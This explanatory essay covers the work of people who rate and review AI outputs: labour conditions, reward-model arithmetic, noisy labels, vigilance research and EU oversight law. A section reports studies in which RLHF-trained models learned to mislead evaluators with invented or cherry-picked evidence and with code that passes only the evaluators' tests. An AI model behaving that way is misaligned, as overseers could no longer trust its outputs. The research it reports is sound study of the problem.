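# Motivation and vigilance in the job of rating and reviewing AI outputs

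## Rating and reviewing AI outputs as a job

Companies that build or use AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. Raters score or compare outputs to create data for training a model or measuring how good it is, and their mistakes become part of that data. Reviewers accept, correct or block an output or action before it takes effect, so their mistakes can affect the world directly. Both jobs consist of long runs of judgments, many of them easy, and a person who has stopped reading closely can still enter a plausible answer every time.

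Whether people keep reading closely depends partly on how long a session lasts, how often a real error turns up, how much they are allowed to decide, and how pay and checking work. Questions like these are older than generative AI. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* traces the psychology of supervising machines back to Tom Sheridan and William Verplank, who in the late 1970s set out ten levels of human control over partly autonomous undersea vehicles.

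### Three working hours

Comparing pairs of answers is the standard job in training. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* quotes the general instructions of Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The rater reads the conversation history, evaluates two models' answers to the same prompt, decides which is better and explains why in writing. A Spanish mathematician who works there told the newspaper that he often writes the prompt as well, and that at least one of the two answers has to contain an error. He checks each answer against the project's criteria for following instructions, accuracy, register and format before choosing the better one.

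A harder version of the job involves mathematics. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend's work on the platform Outlier. He posed a problem with a single final answer, read the model's attempted solution, marked the first incorrect line and wrote the correct step. The model then tried again from that point, and it usually needed three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. If the model solved the problem quickly, the platform counted the problem as too easy and paid nothing, so he could work for an hour and earn nothing.

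For the rater, scoring outputs for evaluation is much like scoring them for training, but the score measures a model instead of training it. The rater typically sees one output, checks it against a rubric and enters a grade. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes cardiologists who devise complex cardiac cases, review an AI system's reports on them and classify its responses. Raters may not know whether their work is used for training or evaluation. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that job posts very commonly omit the final client and refer to the project by a nickname.

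The third job is approval. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and its operator can set it to wait for permission at certain points. In an hour, a software engineer might describe a task to one agent, permit a command from another, open a set of code changes from a third, read or skim them, run the tests, then merge the changes or send them back. Engineers whom Hallsworth met in the San Francisco Bay Area compared this work to a promotion into management, with dozens of agents to supervise. Because most of the requests are routine, people can develop approval fatigue and start to approve by habit.

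### Who sets the pace, the instructions and the pay

Many raters do not work for the laboratory that uses their judgments. Some are contractors on platforms, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as the main brokers. Others work for outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Nairobi, which supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems until Meta ended the engagement in April 2026. The Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, at least 30 of which serve Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (cited in Arends, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, 2026). SOMO also names GlobalLogic, whose staff worked on Google's Gemini models, and Covalen, which does AI training for Meta at its Dublin offices.

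Reviewers are more often employees of the firm that uses the AI system, such as the bank's compliance officer, the hospital's radiologist or the engineer above. Their employer decides how many outputs they must review each day and what else they must finish in that time.

According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for every rating task after signing a contract, and outsiders don't normally see them. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early model from 2022, were one of the first public examples. A typical contract is worth about $500,000, and the work is done in batches. The buyer discards much of the first batches while still narrowing its goals, so raters can work carefully to a standard that changes a week later.

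The pace depends heavily on the client. One rater told Bianet that soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that ran over. A Sama worker told Arends that two systems tracked the 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift, and that one of them, Meta's own, recorded everything from bathroom breaks to productivity.

Pay varies widely by country and credential. Infobae, drawing on the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Outlier's terms let it delay payment during an investigation and close an account without notice. A lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor sets the rates, controls the hours and monitors the screens of people it classifies as contractors.

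Advertised maximums don't show what raters actually earn. La Nación reports that in a study of 35 European contributors to Outlier, earnings averaged €1,214 a month, with some people making more than €4,000 and others barely €100. Most of this evidence consists of interviews, allegations and small samples. It is fairly good evidence of who controls the work, but rather weak evidence of what a typical rater's week is like. Divided control makes the work harder to improve, because a vendor can add breaks but may have no power over the client's deadline that makes people skip them.

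### From preference label to trained model

A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose as better. Developers collect these labels mainly for tasks where answers can't simply be marked right or wrong, such as writing a poem. For maths problems and code, they can often reward a correct result or a passing test directly.

The labels first serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

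P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores both responses equally, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores give high probability to the choices raters made. Lambert notes that almost every developer reduces the rater's answer to "chosen" and "rejected" for this step, even if the rater marked on an eight-point scale how much better A was.

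Next, the AI system generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model takes the raters' place at this stage and scores far more answers than they ever read. Lambert stresses that the model's single score for an answer mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's psychology and the interface. A label that a rater clicked without reading has the same form as a considered one, and training uses both as evidence of what people want.

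### Ability, attention and motivation

A rater can make a bad judgment because she lacks ability, attention or motivation. A rater who knows no cardiology will not notice a dangerous dose, however hard she tries. Another knows the correct dose and wants to get it right, but misses the error after two hours of work because her attention has lapsed. A third is alert and could find the error, but doesn't look up the dose because that would take four unpaid minutes. Better training or selection helps with lack of ability, and shorter sessions may help with lapses of attention, but neither does much about lack of motivation.

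When a reviewer leaves an error uncorrected, it is hard for an observer to tell whether the cause is low motivation or lack of ability. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis on labelling work, reports an experiment in which people checked labels that the researchers presented as the work of an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a label when flagging an error also required them to supply the right value. Low motivation is the natural explanation, since the extra step takes effort, but some participants may have seen that a value was wrong without knowing the right one.

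### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory can describe part of this more exactly. Suppose a reviewer flags some outputs in a mix of faulty and sound ones. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she flags.

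Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. The theory combines them into two quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, regardless of how readily she flags them. At d′ = 0 she is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before she flags an output, so a higher value means fewer flags. Both formulas assume, as a convenient approximation, that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and faulty outputs.

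Take an invented reviewer at two points in a shift:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 60% |
| Misses | 20% | 40% |
| False alarms | 10% | 4% |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.00 |
| c | −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 | −½ (0.25 − 1.75) = 0.75 |

Her detection rate has fallen by 20 points, mostly because she flags errors less readily. Her sensitivity, or ability to tell errors from correct outputs, has hardly changed. If it had stayed at exactly 2.12 while the criterion rose to 0.75, her hit rate would still have dropped to about 62%, which accounts for roughly 18 of the 20 points. Her false alarms have also fallen, so a manager who tracks only those would record an improvement.

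Psychologists call a fall in detection over time on a task the vigilance decrement. It can come from a drop in sensitivity (d′) or a rise in the criterion (c). Beck gives a possible example from labelling, where people became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. That looks like a rising criterion, but people disagree about what is offensive, and without agreed answers nobody can say whether the later labels were worse. Much preference work has the same limit. Computing d′ and c requires knowing which outputs are faulty, which is one reason managers put gold items with known right answers into the queue.

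The two quantities, d′ and c, also do not match the three causes one to one. A person without the necessary knowledge will have a low d′ from the first item. Tiredness can lower d′ or raise c, and so can a rule that requires ten minutes of paperwork for every flag.

### Four ways to arrange the work

Someone who sets up rating work also decides what each person's job consists of. Four terms recur in research on job design:

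- A **routine job** is one narrow task, repeated, with the method, pace and standards set by others. A rater picks the better of two answers all day, on a fixed scale and against a fixed time limit.
- **Job enlargement** adds tasks at the same level of responsibility. The same rater now also tags the topic of each prompt and marks formatting errors.
- **Job rotation** moves people between tasks on a schedule. She compares pairs until eleven, scores single answers until lunch and describes images in the afternoon.
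- **Job enrichment** adds responsibility, discretion, a whole piece of work or knowledge of results. She looks after one subject area, writes its prompts, settles unclear cases, proposes changes to the instructions and finds out how the model did after training.

People often confuse enlargement with enrichment because both make the day more varied. Enrichment also gives the rater more to decide, and the theory behind it attributes its motivating effect to that. Actual jobs can be hard to classify. The mathematics student in circe's account had a good deal of enrichment, since he wrote his own problems and saw at once whether his correction worked. But half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's prompts, at $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50, and other mathematicians had to approve each prompt he wrote.

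### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some reviewers the law has something to say about the job. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems while they are in use, so it does not reach raters who label training data, and it reaches an engineer who approves code only if the system in question counts as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

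- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

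Hallsworth objects that the Act does not address whether these people will have the skills, attention or motivation for the task. He overstates the problem with skills, since the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. He is close to right about attention and motivation. The clause on automation bias concerns awareness of the tendency, but a person who understands over-reliance can still approve an output unread after reviewing hundreds of others. Neither article limits session length or the number of decisions per hour, or mentions pay or job design, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The words "effectively" and "necessary support" arguably imply tolerable working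 conditions, but that reading would need a test of effective oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts this among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

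## How inattentive ratings change a trained model

When raters label answers without reading them, the harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on how they choose. Random choices mostly weaken the training signal. A shortcut that many raters use, such as choosing the longer answer, adds a false signal that the model can learn.

### Coin flips and shortcuts

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Solved for the reward gap, with P as the probability that a rater prefers A to B, it gives the log-odds of that preference:

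r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Take an invented case in which attentive raters prefer the better of two answers 75% of the time and don't care about length. The odds are three to one, so a reward model that fits the labels exactly scores the better answer 1.10 points higher. Now suppose 20% of the labels come from people who aren't reading. If those people flip coins, the better answer wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of the time. If they always choose the longer answer, the result depends on which answer is longer:

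| Labels | Better answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% coin flips | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% choose the longer answer, and the better one is longer | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% choose the longer answer, and the better one is shorter | 60% | 0.41 |

If the better answer is longer in half of the pairs, it wins 70% of the time overall, whether careless raters flip coins or pick the longer answer. A manager who tracks only the overall accuracy of the labels can't tell the two habits apart, but they produce quite different reward models. Coin flips shrink every gap between scores, but the better answer still scores higher, and the buyer can make up for the lost precision by collecting one and a half to two times as many labels. Under the length shortcut, the better answer's lead depends heavily on whether it is longer, and extra labels don't help because they contain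 the same error.

The shortcut can also reverse close decisions. If attentive raters prefer the shorter answer 55% of the time, that answer gets 44% of the labels, and the reward model scores the longer, worse answer 0.24 points higher. This happens whenever more than half but fewer than 62.5% of attentive raters favour the shorter answer.

Length is a realistic shortcut for an inattentive rater to use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look helpful as a common source of error in preference data, and fatigue as one reason human judgments vary.

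### How much random error a reward model tolerates

Reward models can tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. The score fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random.

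The same experiment included a systematic error that shifted ratings along the scale, as a habitually generous rater might. Accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, so a systematic error isn't always harmful. Marking everything one notch too high doesn't favour a particular kind of answer the way rewarding length does.

However, bad labels can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. A coin flip reverses a label only half the time, so swapping 10% of labels corresponds to the 20% of coin flips in the example above. At that level, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of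 labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. In the invented example it would halve at about 23%, so the simple formula seems to be a decent rough guide.

The difference in units also explains why the two experiments appear to conflict. Swapping half of the labels leaves no information about which answer is better, so Wu's models fell to chance. Replacing half of the labels with random ones still leaves the other half intact.

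Wu also found that random error made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic doesn't predict this, since random swaps favour neither long nor short answers. Even raters who choose at random may therefore leave a model favouring long answers.

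It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, the smaller model's preference flipped in 23% of cases if the swaps fell on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and in 40% if they fell on the closest pairs. Raters who skim probably still get the obvious pairs right, so their errors are likely to fall on the close ones, where they do more harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Yet researchers usually simulate bad labels by flipping a random sample, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as a standard protocol. Results showing that models tolerate random flips therefore probably understate the harm from inattention.

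To test whether a damaged reward model leads to worse answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The model trained on unswapped labels judged the selected answers. Those chosen by the model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than random picks. Yet the scores that model gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

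This is one author's work on small models, and the unswapped labels were already very noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. Such estimates may count some honest disagreement as error.

Human labels sometimes match a task's true reward less often than random labels would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences in two simulated control tasks conflicted with the true rewards in 55% and 60% of cases. Random clicking would conflict in about 50%, so inattention alone is a poor explanation. Perhaps the people were judging by something the reward did not measure.

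### Fewer labels, better chosen

If raters make the most errors on close pairs, a developer can drop those pairs or spend more care on them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried dropping them in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They scored every pair with an initial reward model, removed the pairs with small gaps between the two scores, and trained new reward models on the rest. The new models did better despite having less data. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the human label about 83% of the time where the gap was largest, and less than half the time where it was smallest.

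The evidence for dropping close pairs comes from older models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the final results. Dropping these pairs also discards the fine distinctions that a buyer who hires cardiologists presumably wants.

In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labelled everything first, a reward model trained on those labels picked out the likely mistakes, and human raters concentrated on these hard cases. With 6–7% of the usual human effort, the labels became about as accurate as a fully human-labelled set, and AI systems trained on them outperformed systems trained on the full human set. For a buyer, a few careful judgments on hard items may be worth more than many judgments on everything. But a rater in this arrangement sees few easy items, which makes each hour more demanding.

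None of this shows how much careful labeling improves a model in general. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls the relationship between annotation quality and later performance unclear, which makes it hard to decide how much a contract should pay for accuracy.

### Raters who contradict themselves

In the experiments above, the researchers decided which errors to add. Real raters may err in a particular direction, and *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in people who contradict themselves. Its main data on harm come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. The prompts were deliberately chosen to be ones that people disagree about.

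To measure inconsistency, the researchers first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They kept a theme label only if three language models all assigned it. Then, for each rater and each theme in which she had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of her scores

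A value near 1 means her scores within the theme vary as much as a random selection of her scores would. The researchers treat lower values as a sign of stable preferences.

Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those above the median. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If the less consistent raters are also less careful, carelessness makes the labels more lenient, and a model trained on them would learn to treat some harmful requests as acceptable. Beck's labellers of offensive statements also became more lenient as they worked.

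Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix seems to support a figure of about 11%. In the appendix's simulation, they repeatedly drew groups of five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, groups drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and groups drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The 11% figure applies to prompts chosen because they divide people.

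More seriously, the measure may penalise careful raters, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. For example, a prompt asking how a school records grades and one asking what personal details it keeps on its pupils could both come under privacy. The researchers expected the second prompt to get a higher harm score. But a rater who scores the two differently has more variance within the theme than one who gives every privacy prompt a 90. The rater who gives only 90s would look both stricter and more consistent, so some of the 13-point difference could arise without anyone being careless.

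Inattention probably explains some of the inconsistency, but the data don't show how much. The clearest cases come from PRISM, a second dataset, in which people rated AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person gave the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. In one, the AI system had just repeated the user's question, and the rater scored this 47 once and 1 another time. The researchers suspect that she didn't read it the first time. They put only four of the 44 cases in the category that covers careless reading and confusion about the task. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real opinion to report, as when one rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

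A rater clicking without reading could easily produce those three scores too. The researchers classified cases largely by topic, which can't distinguish a rater with no opinion from an inattentive one. They reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but the passage gives no figures, and a rater can pass a check and then skim the next ten items.

Their statistical model is evidence against blaming a few lazy people. Differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variance the model leaves unexplained, while differences between themes account for about half. Occasional lapses by everybody could still produce that pattern. To settle the question, researchers would need repeated items and records of how long each rater spent on them and how far into the session they appeared.

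Wu tested 50 people recruited through Prolific. After participants had chosen the better of two AI answers, he sometimes showed them the rejected one, told them it was their choice and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of these trials. Their justifications were as long as those for real choices and took as long to write. That rules out the laziest clicking, but it doesn't show whether participants had read the two answers closely before choosing.

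### When working conditions push everyone the same way

A shortcut does the most damage when many raters take it, and raters on a project often work under the same conditions. For example, a client that cuts the time allowed for a task usually cuts it for everyone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend this idea to raters' mental state, proposing that sustained stress or distressing material changes what people reward, and that raters with the same vendor, schedule and content may change in the same direction.

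Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from people in the altered state, and the altered state changes the probability of preferring one answer by δ. The overall preference then moves from P₀ to:

P = P₀ + fδ

In one illustration, a fifth of labels shift by 15 percentage points, which turns an even preference of 50% into 53% and raises the reward gap from zero to 0.12. Later training can magnify this gap. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, that keeps the AI system close to its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(gap/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 would more than triple those odds.

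Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because their average rating would still be off. The extra people would also add less information than independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Agreement between raters offers little protection, since people with the same bias agree with each other. If a developer's held-out test labels come from the same workforce, the test will have the same bias as the training data.

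The arithmetic is sound, but whether the effect exists is an open question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data, and all the numbers above are illustrative. They cite documented strain among data workers, but that evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns preference rating. They predict that strained raters favour answers that immediately validate a distressed user's feelings and delay any advice. This is more speculative than the everyday possibility that rushed raters skim and choose what looks thorough.

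They do propose a way to look for the effect. Their audit would give several AI systems 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, and measure whether the validating style appears mainly in answers to distressed users. A first pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. The pilot could show whether the measurements work, but not that raters' stress caused anything, especially since GPT-4o provided preference ratings for that model. Testing for that cause would require the raters' own records, which companies rarely publish, or an experiment that varies working conditions.

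### When training finds what evaluators miss

Careful raters also have blind spots, and training can exploit them. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and write short programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

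The time limits in this study applied only to the people who tested the models, though people often describe it as a study of models trained on hurried judgments. The training rewards came from three other sources. For the questions, one reward model was trained on judgments from people told to do their best without a time limit, and a second was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgments of the programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

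For the evaluation, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes for each program. Correct judgments earned more money. After training, evaluators approved more outputs in all three set-ups, though the outputs were hardly more often correct:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
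| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options. Evaluators erred mostly by accepting wrong answers that looked right. When the reward came from untimed judgments, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but still contained errors.

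Poor motivation doesn't explain this well, because evaluators earned more for accurate judgments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and almost nobody can read that much closely in three minutes. Training labels made without time pressure didn't prevent the problem either. The reward model trained on them produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors, although the two reward models for questions differed in other ways too. Raters need to be attentive, but that is sometimes not enough. They also need the time and tools to check a claim, or they will reward answers that merely look checked.

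The models are now old and small, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still cites Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result on models that mislead evaluators without being trained to. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models being trained to persuade became worse at recognising their own fabricated claims as training went on. Asking such a model to check its own answer would therefore be a poor substitute for a rater who has time to check the source.

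## Setting session length, pace and breaks

Extra time to check a claim helps a rater only if she is still paying attention. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how attention changes over a session, mostly by having people watch for faint or brief signals. Their results are a fair guide to whether breaks help, but they are a poor basis for setting exact hours because hardly any of the experiments involved reading.

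### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 began this line of research. His participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. After the first half hour, they reliably missed more double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three detection curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In the best group, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. The other two groups started at around 70% and ended just above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours.

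Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could each reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding raters to concentrate may not help either.

### Memory load and pace

The decline is larger in some tasks than in others. In 1977, Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies sorted vigilance tasks partly by what the person has to remember. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is in view, while in a successive task, the person compares each item with a standard held in memory. They also sorted tasks by event rate, the number of items per minute, whether faulty or sound. As Klein and Feltmate recount, sensitivity (d′) fell only in successive tasks with an item at least every 2.5 seconds, and not in all of those.

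Parasuraman tested this in 1979 by playing sounds at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous version, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive version, every sound was the same tone, and they listened for one that was slightly louder than usual. Sensitivity fell only in the fast successive version, but hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, so people became less ready to report a signal whatever the memory load or pace.

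In 1995, Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions between them. Most conditions showed some loss of sensitivity. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, on a scale that divides the loss by the ordinary variation in scores. See and colleagues also separated judgments about physical signals, such as brightness, from judgments about symbols, such as digits. The effect of a faster pace, between 5 and 60 items a minute, depended on both distinctions:

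| | Physical signals | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | Loss shrinks modestly as pace rises | Loss grows from near 0 to about 0.5 |
| Standard held in memory | Loss grows from near 0 to about 1.0 | Loss shrinks modestly as pace rises |

Choosing between two answers on the same screen is closest to the top right cell, where a slow pace went with almost no loss. Grading a single answer against a memorised rubric is closer to the bottom right, where slowing down did not help. This suggests keeping the rubric on screen, which takes almost no effort. The suggestion is an extrapolation, though, because raters who read long answers handle far fewer than five items a minute.

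Memory may not be the reason for the difference. Klein and Feltmate point out that in Parasuraman's successive task the signal also closely resembled the other sounds, so people may have become used to the whole stream. They want someone to repeat this kind of classification with better measures of sensitivity.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

A reviewer who can no longer tell faulty items from sound ones (a loss of sensitivity) may need rest. If she still notices faults but has become reluctant to flag them (a higher criterion, c), she may need better information about how many to expect. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the decline in detection during a session. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a higher criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity.

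In 1977, John Swets reviewed several dozen experiments and concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and often explained the whole decline in detections. When sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. One likely cause of the stricter criterion is that people start out expecting more signals than there are and then adjust. Angus Craig's reanalysis of 30 studies supported this explanation.

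The meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to show that sensitivity losses were much more common than Swets thought. The trouble is that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms, and a count of zero cannot fall any further. Take an invented reviewer whose true sensitivity stays at 3.0 while her criterion becomes stricter:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69% | 50% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
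| False alarms recorded in 100 sound items | 0 | 0 |
| Measured d′ | 0.50 − (−2.58) = 3.08 | 0 − (−2.58) = 2.58 |

d′ can't be calculated from a rate of exactly zero, so the analyst here has entered half a false alarm, or 0.5%, both times. Measured sensitivity drops by half a point although her real sensitivity hasn't changed. A manager who checks reviewers with only a few items can easily make the same mistake.

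David Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 by having participants watch a series of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, the researchers included lures, animals without four legs, as often as real targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they calculated it from all the words. When they compared targets with just the lures, which attract more false alarms than the other words, only the criterion changed. Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument the next year on theoretical and methodological grounds.

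Newer studies vary the strength of the signal, which lets researchers separate a third possibility, the lapse, in which a person responds (or fails to respond) without taking in the item. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger dataset, they found more lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. The title of a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, listed in the editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing "but not sensitivity". The editorial also describes a proposal by Skinner and Giesbrecht that more researchers use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from the criterion.

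The evidence now favours stricter criteria and lapses as the usual causes, though sensitivity does fall in some demanding tasks. Klein and Feltmate think dismissing such losses altogether is unwarranted. Lapses are probably the most important of the three for rating work, since clicking without reading is a lapse.

### Why attention declines

There are four competing explanations for why a reviewer's judgments get worse as she works. According to the depletion account, close attention uses up her limited mental resources faster than she can replace them, so she has less left for each item. According to the underload account, the work is dull and requires so little of her that she stops directing her attention, works by habit and thinks about something else.

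Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that a person's supply of attention stays constant during a session, but she controls it less as the session goes on. In their account, the mind wanders by default, and she has to exert control to keep it on the task. As her control declines, more of her attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues attribute the decline to opportunity cost. People can attend to only a few things at once, so a rater who reads closely gives up the chance to plan her evening or look at her phone. As the session goes on, she has less to gain from the task, and the alternatives become more attractive. She feels this as effort and eventually shifts her attention.

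These accounts make different predictions about what a manager could change. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, set out most of those about reward. Several of the others are inferences from the mechanism:

| Explanation | Breaks | Rewards | More interesting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restore the supply | Don't stop the decline and may speed it up | Helps only if it is also less demanding |
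| Underload | Interrupt the monotony | Help | Helps |
| Failing control | Help if she returns with the goal fresh in mind | Help if they keep her exerting control | Helps |
| Opportunity cost | Help if she can do what was tempting her | Help while she still has enough to gain | Helps |

All four accounts allow for breaks to help, so an experiment showing that they do can't decide between them. Rewards are a better test.

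### Small losses throughout, or one large loss at the end

Esterman and colleagues had already found that rewards made people more accurate overall but did not slow their decline. That result fits the depletion account, but it also fits the opportunity-cost account, because when people earn a little on each item, they have less left to earn as the session goes on. The new experiments kept the amount at stake constant.

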